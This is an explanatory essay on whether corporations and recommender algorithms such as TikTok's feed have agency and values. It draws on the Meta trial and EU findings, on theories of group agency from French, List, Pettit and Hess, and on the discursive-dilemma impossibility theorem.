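# Whether corporations and recommender algorithms have agency and values of their own

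## The three questions and the terms they turn on

People often describe companies and software as if they had aims. A newspaper reports that a company wants to enter a market, and a parent complains that an app wants a child's attention. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such sentences are literally true. Some hold that a company, and perhaps some software, has goals of its own. Others hold that only human beings have goals, and that when we say what a company or an app wants, we are conveniently describing what certain people want. The dispute matters in practice because courts and regulators have to decide who is responsible for what companies and their software do.

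Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens TikTok at eleven at night to watch one clip and is still watching at one in the morning. The next video always starts automatically, the feed never ends, and the videos suit her well enough that she never quite decides to stop. According to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU. The girl's father says the algorithm wants her to stay up, while her mother says the company does.

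The father may mean that engineers and managers at TikTok want her to keep watching. He may be describing a pattern: whatever she does, the feed tends to show her something that keeps her watching. Or he may mean that the software contains a goal and acts on it, as a person would.

The mother's sentence is just as loose. She could mean the chief executive, most of the managers, the shareholders, or the company itself, regardless of who works there. A trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 depended partly on this ambiguity. A 20-year-old woman alleges that Instagram and YouTube hooked her as a child, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Instagram's owner Meta, testified before the jury. WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that her lawyers set out to show that he was involved in all the company's big decisions, which comes close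 to reading "Meta wants" as "Zuckerberg wants". *Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026), CNN's account of the hearing, describes an email that the plaintiff's lawyer attributed to a Meta employee. In it, she told Zuckerberg that allowing beauty filters on Instagram was the wrong decision, but that she would support it anyway. So a decision of Meta's need not be what everyone at Meta thinks best, though it could still be only what Zuckerberg thinks best.

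### Three questions with separate answers

Is a company or a recommender algorithm an agent? Whose values does its behaviour express? Who is responsible for the harm it does? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, as a few simple cases show.

A guard dog notices a stranger at the gate, aims to keep him out, and acts accordingly. The dog is an agent in a modest sense. But if it bites the postman, nobody thinks it has done something morally wrong, and the owner is held responsible.

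A dairy sells a batch of contaminated milk although every worker followed a sound procedure. Under strict liability, a rule that the law applies in the food industry among others, the dairy must pay for the harm even if nobody can show negligence or intent. Here a company is liable for a fault in its product for which no one inside it deserves blame, and the court need not ask whether the dairy has a mind. (The reverse also worries philosophers: a harm so large that the blame due to individuals seems to fall short of it.)

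Infinite scroll, the feature that makes the teenager's list endless, is plainly not an agent, because it doesn't represent anything or have any goals. But somebody chose it for a purpose, so one can still ask whose values it serves.

Regulators use this separation in practice. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes platforms responsible for their effects on users (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Under the Act, the Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual turnover without first deciding whether TikTok is an agent in its own right or a name for many people working under contracts.

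### Agents and moral agents

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) defines an intentional agent by three conditions. It has states that represent how things are, which function as beliefs. It has states that specify how it would like things to be, which function as desires or goals. And it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. His example is a man who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there. "Intentional" is used here in the philosophical sense of having beliefs and goals about something, which covers more than doing a thing on purpose.

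Even a simple machine can meet this definition of an agent, which does not require feelings or consciousness. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a small robot on a table strewn with bottles. When it detects a bottle on its side, it rolls to it and stands it up. When all the bottles are upright, it does nothing. A photograph of a fallen bottle can fool the robot, and since it can be wrong about the bottles, it must in some way represent them. Pettit counts the robot as an agent, along with birds, cats and dogs, but not trees.

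The teenager's feed looks like a candidate for agency by this generous standard, because it holds predictions about what she will watch, has a quantity to increase, and picks videos accordingly. One could dispute whether the predictions work as beliefs and the quantity as a goal. List's own argument concerns machines that make high-stakes decisions fairly autonomously, and he allows that weaker systems may be better seen as "advanced tools".

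A moral agent can also judge its own choices as right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond to those judgements. It need not be good; a fraudster is a moral agent. On List's account, a moral agent can be blamed for a choice only if it also has access to the relevant information and control over which option it takes. A person may therefore escape blame for a particular act if others withheld that information from her through no fault of her own.

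Pettit explains why a dog isn't fit to be held responsible. An owner who wags a finger at it over a wet patch on the carpet is training it with rewards and penalties. The same technique would tend to work on a person only if she didn't notice it, since most people resent attempts to condition them. Holding her responsible means openly appealing to reasons she can understand and presuming that she could have acted on them.

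Companies are harder to classify than dogs. According to List, an organisation can judge what is permissible through its compliance department or ethics committee, and then act on that judgement. An individualist will answer that the people on the committee do the judging.

### What a corporation is and what a recommender does

A business corporation is an organisation that the law treats as an entity separate from the people in it. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Pettit picks out three features. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot pull their capital out of the business ("asset lock-in"). If the company goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot pursue the shareholders' personal wealth ("limited liability"). If a shareholder goes bankrupt, their creditors cannot seize the company's assets ("entity shielding"). One result is that no single group of people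 can stand in for the company, whereas one may say that what a club does, its members do. A corporation has directors who govern it, shareholders who invest in it, and managers and workers whom it employs.

In 1246 Pope Innocent IV called corporate bodies such as the University of Paris *persona ficta*, a made-up person. Theologians generally took this to mean a pretend person, while lawyers took it to mean a real but artificial one. Innocent insisted that the Church could not excommunicate such a person because it had no immortal soul, but the lawyers argued that the law could still hold it responsible and impose worldly penalties. Pettit broadly agrees with the lawyers.

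Lawmakers grant legal personhood for practical reasons, and it does not by itself establish agency or moral standing. *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law* (Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues) summarises a proposal by the philosopher Jon Garthoff to divide legal personhood into standing, roughly the possession of rights, and liability, roughly the possession of obligations. An infant has standing without liability. Garthoff argues that a corporation has moral obligations because it has procedures for deliberating and acting, but no moral standing because it feels nothing.

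A recommender algorithm is software that selects and orders items for each user. Examples include TikTok's "For You" feed and the systems behind most news, shopping and video services. From a catalogue too large for anyone to browse, the software estimates how a user would respond to various items and shows those with the best combined score. It then records what the user does and uses that record to improve its next estimates. Engineers and managers choose which responses count as success, and the software learns from users' behaviour which items produce those responses.

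That division of labour explains much of the later argument about values. Suppose the teenager lingers on a few videos about loneliness. The feed may then show her two hundred more without anyone at the company having decided that it should. In November 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, said that the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, and less on implicit signals such as how long they watch. These signals can differ sharply from users' stated preferences, for example late at night.

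A recommender algorithm is set to maximize some quantity, which engineers call its "objective function". The name isn't evidence that the algorithm has an objective in the way a person does.

### Three senses of "value"

People who argue about what a feed or a company values often mean different things by the word.

A *value pursued* is an end that a system's behaviour reliably promotes, whether or not anything in the system accepts that end as a reason. A single late night is little evidence of one. It would be stronger evidence if the feed kept returning to whatever held the girl's attention after she had tried to steer it away. Martin reports that the Commission found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. If the Commission is right, this is some evidence of a value pursued, although software that is merely bad at using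 her taps could look much the same from outside.

A *value endorsed* is an end that a subject accepts as a reason and can defend, revise or give up. Pettit's distinction between reporting an attitude and avowing it helps explain endorsement. Someone who reports that she seems to want a quieter life may later say that she misread herself. If she avows that desire, she has made up her mind; she may change it, but she can't excuse herself by saying that she was wrong about what she wanted. A ranking system does not avow anything merely by increasing watch time. A company, by contrast, has spokespersons who make commitments in its name. Pettit thinks those commitments express the company's own attitudes, while a sceptic attributes them only to the spokespersons and the people who authorised them.

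A *value embedded* is an end that designers or operators built into an artefact through their choices. Some writers define it more strictly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising work by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, quotes a definition on which an artefact embodies a value only if the designers intended it and proper use of the artefact realises it. On that definition, a feed that its makers meant to inform people, but that mostly keeps them awake, embodies neither value, though it may still pursue the end of keeping them awake.

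The Los Angeles testimony shows how easily the senses can be confused. Duffy and colleagues describe a 2022 internal document that listed "milestones" for Instagram, with average time on the platform rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that milestones are goals. He said they were what the company expected to see if it did good work, and that it had previously set time-based goals but now focused on "utility and value". Block and Sulkin (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Courtroom Reckoning*, quote him denying that he is trying to maximise time spent.

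His denial is about what the company endorses. The document shows what the company expected and measured, and perhaps what it planned. Neither the denial nor the document establishes what the ranking software promoted once it was running. A company can sincerely disown an end that its software pursues, so the denial could be true and the teenager's parents could still have a point. But this doesn't justify taking the testimony at face value, since a chief executive defending his company in court has an obvious interest in how he describes its aims.

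TikTok's dispute with its critics follows the same pattern. In Computer Weekly's report *European Commission*, Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech says the app's addictive design is a business model, not an accident. This is a claim about embedding, since it implies that somebody chose the design. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), made a different charge, that TikTok had not properly assessed how its design could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. A company can fail in these ways without wanting to harm anyone. TikTok called the findings categorically false, a reply too broad to show which of these claims it was denying.

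### The main positions

*Individualism* is the view that only human beings act, value and bear responsibility, so talk of what a company wants is shorthand or metaphor. Pettit describes and rejects a legal version in which a company is only a web of contracts and "thinks" only figuratively, as when we say the market thinks bank shares cost too much. According to Mansell and colleagues, Tobey Scharding draws on Kant's ethics to defend an individualist view of blame, arguing that responsibility is inalienable and that business ethicists should therefore trace what each person contributed to a wrong instead of blaming the corporation.

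*Group-agent realism* is the view that some organised collectives really are agents, over and above their members. List's main reason for it is that social scientists must ascribe goals to firms and states to explain their behaviour. He doesn't count pedestrians on a street as a group agent, or workers who go on strike together, even though the strikers act jointly.

*Interpretivism*, which List traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is the view that to be an agent is to be reliably explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and goals. Some of its defenders use it to support the claim that companies are agents. List prefers a stronger standard, on which successful prediction is good evidence of agency but not the same thing. If the father can predict the feed well, across many situations, by supposing that it wants his daughter to keep watching, an interpretivist can call it an agent.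 List would still ask whether it has the states that his definition requires.

The fourth position, the *instrument view*, is that an algorithm is only a tool, and any aims it seems to have belong to whoever built or deployed it. A person can hold this view about feeds and still be a realist about companies. For her, "the algorithm wants you to stay" is shorthand for "the company wants you to stay", which may be literally true. An individualist has to translate both sentences into statements about people. Business ethicists have long argued over whether corporations are moral agents and have not reached a consensus, as Mansell and colleagues observe.

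### Which evidence bears on which question

People disagree about what agency requires, so measurement alone cannot settle whether a company or a recommender algorithm is an agent. Philosophical argument has to settle the standard. Formal results about voting can then show whether a group's judgements may differ from its members', and observation can show whether a given system behaves as the standard requires. Psychologists can also test when people ascribe minds to companies and machines. This reveals how the ordinary concept works, but people may apply it wrongly.

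There is more empirical evidence about values. Tests of a working feed provide evidence of the value it pursues, and outsiders can run some of them. Martin reports that a Commission official told journalists the investigators' testing did not need access to TikTok's exact algorithm. Learning what people built the feed to do requires design documents and records of decisions, and the Commission also obtained internal documents. Public statements are the most direct evidence of endorsement, but also the easiest to fake. They are stronger evidence when a company has kept to them despite some disadvantage to itself.

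On responsibility, court rulings are authoritative about liability, but only within one legal system and on the facts before the court. They carry less weight on moral blame, because a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone did wrong. The Commission's findings against TikTok are weaker evidence still, because they are preliminary and the company may yet rebut them.

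## Philosophical arguments that a corporation is an agent

The Meta employee who opposed beauty filters on Instagram but promised Zuckerberg her support anyway assumed that there was a company decision to support. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of what makes a decision the company's and not just that of whoever is in charge.

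### Peter French on company decisions

French starts from what he calls a corporation's internal decision structure. It consists of a chart of roles, showing who answers to whom and who may decide what, and a set of rules for telling which decisions count as the company's own. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as requiring a majority vote. Others come from the company's established policies, so even people who have the authority to decide and follow the procedure act for the company's reasons only if their decision also fits those policies.

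His example is Gulf Oil deciding whether to join a uranium cartel. Junior managers write factual reports, legal opinions and financial forecasts, which go up the organizational chart to three executives. By then so many people have shaped the papers that any one writer's private reasons matter little. The executives vote to join. Because Gulf's rules let them settle the matter by voting, we can truly describe the event both as three people voting and as Gulf Oil deciding to join the cartel. If the same three had agreed on it over dinner, where they had no authority to decide, we could say only that three people agreed.

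Suppose that one of them voted yes to please his boss and another to get home early. If Gulf's policy is to seek profitable agreements, and the papers showed that the cartel would be one, then on French's view Gulf joined because it expected to profit, not for either executive's reason. He relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that the same event can be intentional under one description and not under another. A woman who flips a light switch, and so alerts a burglar she doesn't know about, flips the switch intentionally but does not intentionally alert the burglar. Likewise, the executive who wanted to get home may have intended only to cast a vote, while Gulf intended to join the cartel.

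An individualist can accept nearly all of this. In chess, moving a piece of wood can count as giving check, but the same player does both, so the rules add a description of the act without adding an agent. French therefore needs a further reason to think that "Gulf decided" refers to a new agent and isn't just a legal description of what three executives did.

Critics also objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their organization charts prescribe. A chief executive may settle a question privately and then put it to a board that always approves. The outcome would still be the company's decision under the rules, but the rules would explain very little about why it was made.

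### From a robot to a company

List and Pettit (2011) also argue in *Group agency* that some groups are agents over and above their members. They begin with a robot that stands fallen bottles upright and ask what a group would have to do to resemble it.

To qualify as an agent, the robot has to cope with bottles of different sizes, at different distances and in different directions. Lifting a bottle once isn't enough. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to face the sun but only has to cope with changes in the sun's angle. He finds it implausible to call the sunflower an agent.

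The robot sometimes fails, for example by missing a bottle in the dark or knocking one off the table while trying to lift it. Pettit excuses such failures because they happen in abnormal conditions. He requires an independent standard of what is normal, because otherwise we could call conditions abnormal whenever a system failed, and any system would pass the test.

Now take a chain of bakeries. It has something like beliefs in its stock records and cost forecasts, which managers rely on and correct when they turn out wrong. It has something like goals in its profit target and its plan to open ten shops. It also acts on both. When a bad harvest pushes up the price of flour, the buyers report it, the finance department revises its forecast, and the chain charges more for a loaf. Had the harvest been good, it would probably have held its prices and opened the shops sooner. If the head buyer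 retires in the middle of this, her successor will do much the same. Pettit thinks that a company's decision procedures support predictions of just this kind, about how it would revise its judgements and what it would then do, even after a change of staff. (He doesn't require the company to feel anything, and many critics part from him there.)

Some strangers on a beach might see a child in trouble in the sea and form a human chain to reach her. They act together and succeed, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful people might think of. The bakery chain has established ways of making new plans and the strangers have none, so on Pettit's account only the bakery chain is a group agent.

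Bees in a hive adjust together to new food sources and nesting sites more or less mechanically, but Pettit assumes that people can form a group agent only by knowingly going along with what the group requires of them. They needn't do so gladly or have a real choice, so a worker who would starve without the job is still a member. A company can therefore pursue ends that most of its staff only tolerate.

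Drawing on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, Pettit argues that members can accept a person or a committee as the voice of the group, whose statements settle what the group aims at and believes. Suppose the bakery chain's officers borrow a million euros and agree to repay it over five years. Pettit points out that shareholders cannot escape the debt by claiming that the officers misread the company's intentions. They might have had a case if the officers had merely been reporting the results of a survey. But by signing the contract, the officers gave the company the intention to repay, and the other members now have to act accordingly.

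Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, notes that on Pettit's theory a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, and that it is hard to see how they could do this without already being a group agent. Pettit's later emphasis on individual acquiescence suggests a solution. If each founder separately agrees to treat the board's word as the company's, nobody has to assume that a group agent already existed. But the company then starts to look like a product of individual agreements, as some individualists had already claimed.

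Those individualists argue that a company, like a market, consists of contracts and so is not an agent. Pettit replies that this doesn't follow. Trees and animals both consist of cells, but the fact that trees are not agents doesn't show that animals aren't. A company has a decision-making structure, which a market lacks. I think Pettit is right about the inference, but he still has to show that such a structure is enough for agency.

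### Is talk of company agency indispensable?

List argues from the way we explain what companies do:

1. We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are intentional agents.

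His evidence that we need such ascriptions comes from the social sciences. Economists who study the firm treat it as a rational actor, and List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested, calculating agent better than any human. Scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List counts a firm or state as an agent despite internal disagreement, provided that we still have to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour.

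The economists' model doesn't show whether we have to treat a firm as an agent or whether doing so is only convenient, because it fits a shop with a single owner equally well. In that case, the "firm" that maximises profit is just the owner, who wants to make money. Similarly, Moen (2023) argues in *Groups as fictional agents* that theorists who write that Country A "desires" to cut its defence spending usually don't believe that a country is an agent. They are abstracting from the attitudes of the people who decide.

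Realists have a better argument than the fact that social scientists talk this way. As Moen reports, List and Pettit compare a group's members to a person's neurons. A person can act on the same intention with her neurons in many different configurations, so a complete list of neural events would leave out something we learn from knowing her intention. Similarly, a list of who did what at the bakery chain would explain how the price of bread rose in March, but it would not show that the price would have risen even if different people had worked there, which a competitor wants to know. An individualist can add that anyone in those jobs would have had similar incentives. But she is then describing the organisation, and the remaining dispute is whether an organisation that channels incentives so reliably should count as an agent.

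Moen answers that people, unlike neurons, act strategically. Members of a group can control the agenda, or vote against their own beliefs, to get the outcome they want. Moen also adopts Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He says List and Pettit accept this principle too.

In a concrete version of one of his abstract examples, three directors all believe that a machine in their factory is dangerous. They hold one vote on whether it is dangerous and another on whether a dangerous machine would mean closing the factory, and the two results determine the decision. Two directors want above all to keep the factory open and, unsure how the others will vote, vote that the machine is safe. The company's official view is now that the machine is safe, which no director believes. This is baffling if we treat the company as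 an agent and the directors as its eyes and ears, because the evidence was in plain view, but the two directors' motives explain it.

The example is good evidence that some company behaviour makes sense only at the level of the members, but not that all of it does. We sometimes have to explain a person's odd behaviour by a stroke or a drug, without concluding that she was never an agent. Moen can also attribute a vote to the agenda-setter whichever way it goes, so we learn little from his explanation without independent evidence of what the agenda-setter wanted, such as an email or a bonus scheme. With that evidence, his kind of explanation is hard to improve on. We rarely have such evidence for the routine behaviour of a large company, where thousands of people follow procedures that few of them chose, so treating the company as an agent may be the best we can do. But this shows only that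 people with limited knowledge need the idea of a corporate agent, and List's opponents can say that someone who knew enough about the members wouldn't.

The idea that corporations are agents might be false even if we can't do without it. List compares it to our belief in gravity and electromagnetic fields, which we accept because we can't explain certain physical events without them. But scientists also rely on assumptions they know are false. An astronomer may treat a planet as a point to calculate its orbit, and nobody concludes that planets have no size. List can reply that we have other evidence about the size of planets, and he allows for special reasons to doubt what a theory implies. The individualist will then say that we have other evidence about companies too, since we know that they consist of people and that the people do the thinking. List's argument therefore shifts the burden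 of proof to the individualist without settling the matter, and he claims only that the belief is provisionally justified.

One can also accept that companies are real but deny that they are agents. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting holds that groups have as good a claim as individuals to count as entities, and that our words for them refer to something real provided we can manipulate it. But he denies that a group can be an agent in its own right. A government can manipulate a company, for example by raising its taxes, but this doesn't show that the company is an agent, since engineers can manipulate a river, which is real but has no desires.

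### Dennett, Tollefsen and List on interpretation

By Dennett's definition, something is an agent if it is useful to describe it as one. Taking what he calls the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will act rationally on them. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett says that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. The solar system is not one, because we predict it better from physical laws. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this interpretivist approach to organisations and argues that some of them are agents.

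List agrees that companies pass Dennett's test, but he treats passing it only as evidence of agency, much as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles rather than as the disease itself.

The difference between List's definition and interpretivism matters in unusual cases. A shell company might have no staff and a sole owner who makes every decision. We could predict its purchases very well by supposing that it wants to buy property cheaply. An interpretivist therefore seems to have a reason to call it an agent, although she might answer that we could predict its purchases just as well by thinking about the owner. List can say that the predictions succeed because the owner has goals, and that the company has none of its own. Another firm might be so secretive that no outsider can predict what it will do. It may still be an agent on List's definition, while an interpretivist has to appeal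 to what a better-informed observer could predict.

Pettit and List wrote *Group agency* together but don't entirely agree about what an agent is. Moen notes that Pettit relies on Dennett's account, while List requires more. Companies can still meet List's stricter standard because he thinks the required states can exist in different materials, including brains, electronic circuits and organised groups of people. He suggests viewing a group agent as an artificial intelligence whose hardware is social.

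### How a company could have values

If a company is an agent with goals, it might also have values that aren't simply its managers' values. A possible example is a policy that outlasts the people who made it. Suppose the founder of an engineering firm ordered two independent inspections of every bridge after a fatal accident. She has since died, the engineers who knew her have retired, and most of the current staff privately think one inspection would be enough. They still inspect twice because the budget provides for it and new recruits learn that this is how the firm works.

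The philosopher Kendy Hess's work suggests that this could be the firm's own commitment. According to Pankratz's *Grounded Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities* (2026), Hess holds that a company's structure embodies a "rational point of view", an integrated set of commitments about fact and value from which the company can deliberate and act. No individual member has to share it fully. Hess counts everyone embedded in the workforce as a member, including support staff but not outside consultants, because the structure consists of relationships that shape how people there think, communicate and justify what they do. Pankratz adds that French, List and Pettit tend to favour official procedures and neglect the unwritten practices that also shape a company.

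The double inspections are evidence of a value pursued, since the firm reliably spends money on safety. They may also show a value embedded, if an organisation can carry one as an artefact does, because the founder built the practice in and it may now continue out of habit. Before saying that the firm endorses safety, we would want to see it treat safety as a reason. If the board rejected a proposal to drop one inspection, that would be some evidence if it did so after reviewing the accident record, but not if it only wanted to avoid rewriting the forms. Even in the better case, an individualist will say that the directors did the endorsing. Hess could reply that they reasoned from the firm's commitments and not their own, as a judge may apply a law that she would have voted against.

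Companies also announce values that may have little to do with how they behave. A bank's mission statement might put customers first, while the bank promotes branch managers according to how many accounts they open and spends most of its discretionary budget on sales. A manager who talks a customer out of an account he doesn't need damages her career, even though she is serving the mission. After some years, most of the senior managers will be people who opened a lot of accounts. The bank reliably pursues the goal of opening accounts, even if that goal isn't written down anywhere.

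Pettit's account of commitment offers a way to judge whether the mission statement is still evidence of what the bank values. When someone says "I'll be there", others believe her partly because she would lose something by breaking her word. A company that signs a loan agreement also stands to lose something if it breaks the agreement. It usually risks much less with a mission statement, because customers would struggle to enforce it and few people would notice a branch ignoring it. The statement would be stronger evidence if the bank had once fired a highly profitable manager for mistreating customers. The bank example is also awkward for French, because we would have to decide whether the bank's "established policy" is the statement or the promotion criteria.

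A bad enough conflict would also weaken the case that the bank is an agent at all. Pettit expects an agent to have a coherent practical agenda, and the corporate point of view that Hess describes is supposed to be integrated. If the compliance department regularly undoes what the sales department does, and no single set of aims predicts what the bank will do next, it may be better to describe the bank as two departments working against each other than as a single agent.

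### The charge that it is all metaphor

Many people will feel that these philosophers have taken a figure of speech literally, since it is unclear where a company would be if it were an agent distinct from its members. Pankratz reports that critics call such agents "ghostly" and "spooky", and that Hess answers by treating them as material things. In Hess's view, a company is made up of its members, however scattered, and is held together by their continuing willingness to fill their roles. Pankratz compares a company and its members to a statue and its clay. The company exists because of its organised members, but its capacities belong to the organised whole. This account makes the company less mysterious but gives a sceptic little reason to believe it has those capacities. Pankratz aims to clarify Hess's view, not to defend it.

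In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three ways of treating group agency as a fiction. One is the philosopher Anthony Quinton's view that when we ascribe beliefs or desires to a group, we are indirectly ascribing them to its members. According to Moen, Pettit accepts that we speak metaphorically when we ascribe beliefs or desires to the bond market or the electorate. But he thinks an organised group can't always adopt its members' views, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent.

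Hobbes held that a group has no mind or voice of its own, and that the attitudes we credit to it belong to whoever represents it. This is plainly right about a company under a dictator. Hobbes thought it was also true of a committee, where the majority speaks for everyone. Pettit takes the idea of an authorised voice from Hobbes, but objects that the majority's positions may contradict one another.

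The remaining possibility is that we model companies as agents only because it helps us explain and predict what they do. Pettit replies, following Dennett, that if the model works, the agency is not fictional. Moen objects that the model may work only because of what the individuals in the company are doing, in which case it is a useful fiction. Successful predictions can't settle this disagreement, since both Pettit and Moen expect them. Pettit needs to show that members don't control the group's attitudes, and he relies on the same contradictions between majority votes to do so.

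## Voting results that separate a group's judgments from its members'

Pettit's reply to the fictionalists depends on cases where people with consistent views produce majority votes that contradict one another. For example, three managers at a social media company might agree to launch a new feature if it would raise use of the app and is safe for teenagers, and otherwise to drop it. Manager A thinks it meets both conditions. B thinks it would raise use but isn't safe. C thinks it is safe but wouldn't raise use.

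| | Would it raise use? | Is it safe? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are logically consistent. But A and B think the feature would raise use, A and C think it is safe, and B and C oppose launching it, and each pair is a majority. If the company adopts all three majority views, it believes that the feature meets both conditions for a launch and that it shouldn't be launched.

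The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. Pettit calls the general version the "discursive dilemma", because it can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions. The problem can also occur in reverse. In an example from Kornhauser and Sager that Pettit uses in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), a defendant must get a retrial if the first trial relied on inadmissible evidence or on a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

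### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule may not help the managers, because List and Pettit (2002) prove in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that a large family of rules all fail.

Let P stand for "the feature would raise use" and Q for "the feature is safe". Then P ∧ Q means that both are true, which under the managers' agreement is equivalent to "we should launch", and ¬(P ∧ Q) means that they aren't both true. Let X be the set of propositions that the n members have to judge, and let Φᵢ be the set of those that member i accepts. A voting rule F takes all the members' sets and produces a set Φ for the group.

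List and Pettit assume that each member's set of judgements is complete, consistent and deductively closed, and they ask for a rule that gives the group a set with the same three properties. They also place three conditions on the rule itself.

| Requirement | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The group takes a side on every proposition. | For every φ in X, φ ∈ Φ or ¬φ ∈ Φ |
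| Consistency | It never accepts both a proposition and its negation. | For no φ in X are both φ ∈ Φ and ¬φ ∈ Φ |
| Deductive closure | It accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. | If Φ entails ψ, and ψ is in X, then ψ ∈ Φ |
| Universal domain | The rule works whatever combination of rational views the members hold. | F is defined for every profile (Φ₁, …, Φₙ) of complete, consistent and closed sets |
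| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who holds which views. | F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φ_σ(1), …, Φ_σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members |
| Systematicity | The group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. | There is one function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1} such that φ ∈ Φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 if not |

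The theorem is that no rule meets all six requirements if a group has at least two members and X contains at least P, Q, P ∧ Q and ¬(P ∧ Q).

The managers' own votes prove the result for a group of three. Anonymity means that the rule's answer can't depend on who supports a proposition, and systematicity means that it can't depend on which proposition they support. Two propositions with the same number of supporters must therefore get the same answer. A and B support P, A and C support Q, and B and C support ¬(P ∧ Q), so the group must accept all three propositions or none.

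If the rule accepts P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q), closure requires it to accept P ∧ Q too, which contradicts ¬(P ∧ Q). If it accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q, since it hasn't accepted the negation. But P ∧ Q entails P, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't accept P. The rule fails in both cases, and universal domain requires it to handle these votes.

For a larger group with an odd number of members, we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so all three still have equal support. With an even number, we can have half the members accept P ∧ Q and half accept its negation. The rule must then accept both or neither, but it isn't allowed to do either.

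The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so requiring two-thirds support or unanimity won't help. The obvious condition to question is systematicity, which List and Pettit call "undeniably a demanding condition". A company might have good reasons to use one procedure to decide whether a feature is safe and another to decide whether to launch it.

### Ways out and what they cost

The managers could vote only on the two premises and let the decision follow. This premise-based rule gives up systematicity. A majority judges that the feature would raise use and a majority judges that it is safe, so the company launches it, even though two of its three managers judged that it shouldn't.

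With more premises, the group's judgment can even contradict that of every member. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. All three therefore oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has a majority, so majority voting on the premises commits the group to it.

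The rule also requires the members to agree on which questions are the premises. B may be more confident that a launch would be a mistake than she is about any of the reasons, and may want to start from the decision and work back to the reasons.

If the company votes only on the conclusion, it follows the majority's view of the launch and drops the feature, two votes to one. But it then has no settled view about why. To be consistent, it must deny that the feature would raise use, that it is safe, or both. Its engineers wouldn't know whether to work on the feature's safety or its appeal. Many people think that groups should discuss their reasons before deciding, but Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that this ideal leaves open whether a group should vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

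Groups often settle connected questions months apart, and earlier decisions then limit later ones. List and Pettit's example is a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending on everything else. If our managers take their questions one at a time and never contradict the record, the order determines what the company ends up believing:

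| Order of votes | Raises use? | Safe? | Launch? | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use, safety, launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | A majority opposed the launch |
| Launch, use, safety | Yes | No | No | A majority thought it safe |
| Launch, safety, use | No | Yes | No | A majority thought it would raise use |

Nobody's opinions change from row to row. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore decide whether the company launches and, if it refuses, whether its official reason is teenagers' safety or weak demand.

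The other ways to avoid contradiction are less useful for a company that wants to draw on all its managers' views. If it accepts only what more than two-thirds of them support, it will never contradict itself on these three questions. But with three managers, that requires unanimity, and these managers don't all agree on any of the questions, so the company would have no views on them. Majority voting also works if the managers can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. The majority's views then match those of the middle manager, which are consistent, but a company can't count on its managers' opinions following this pattern.

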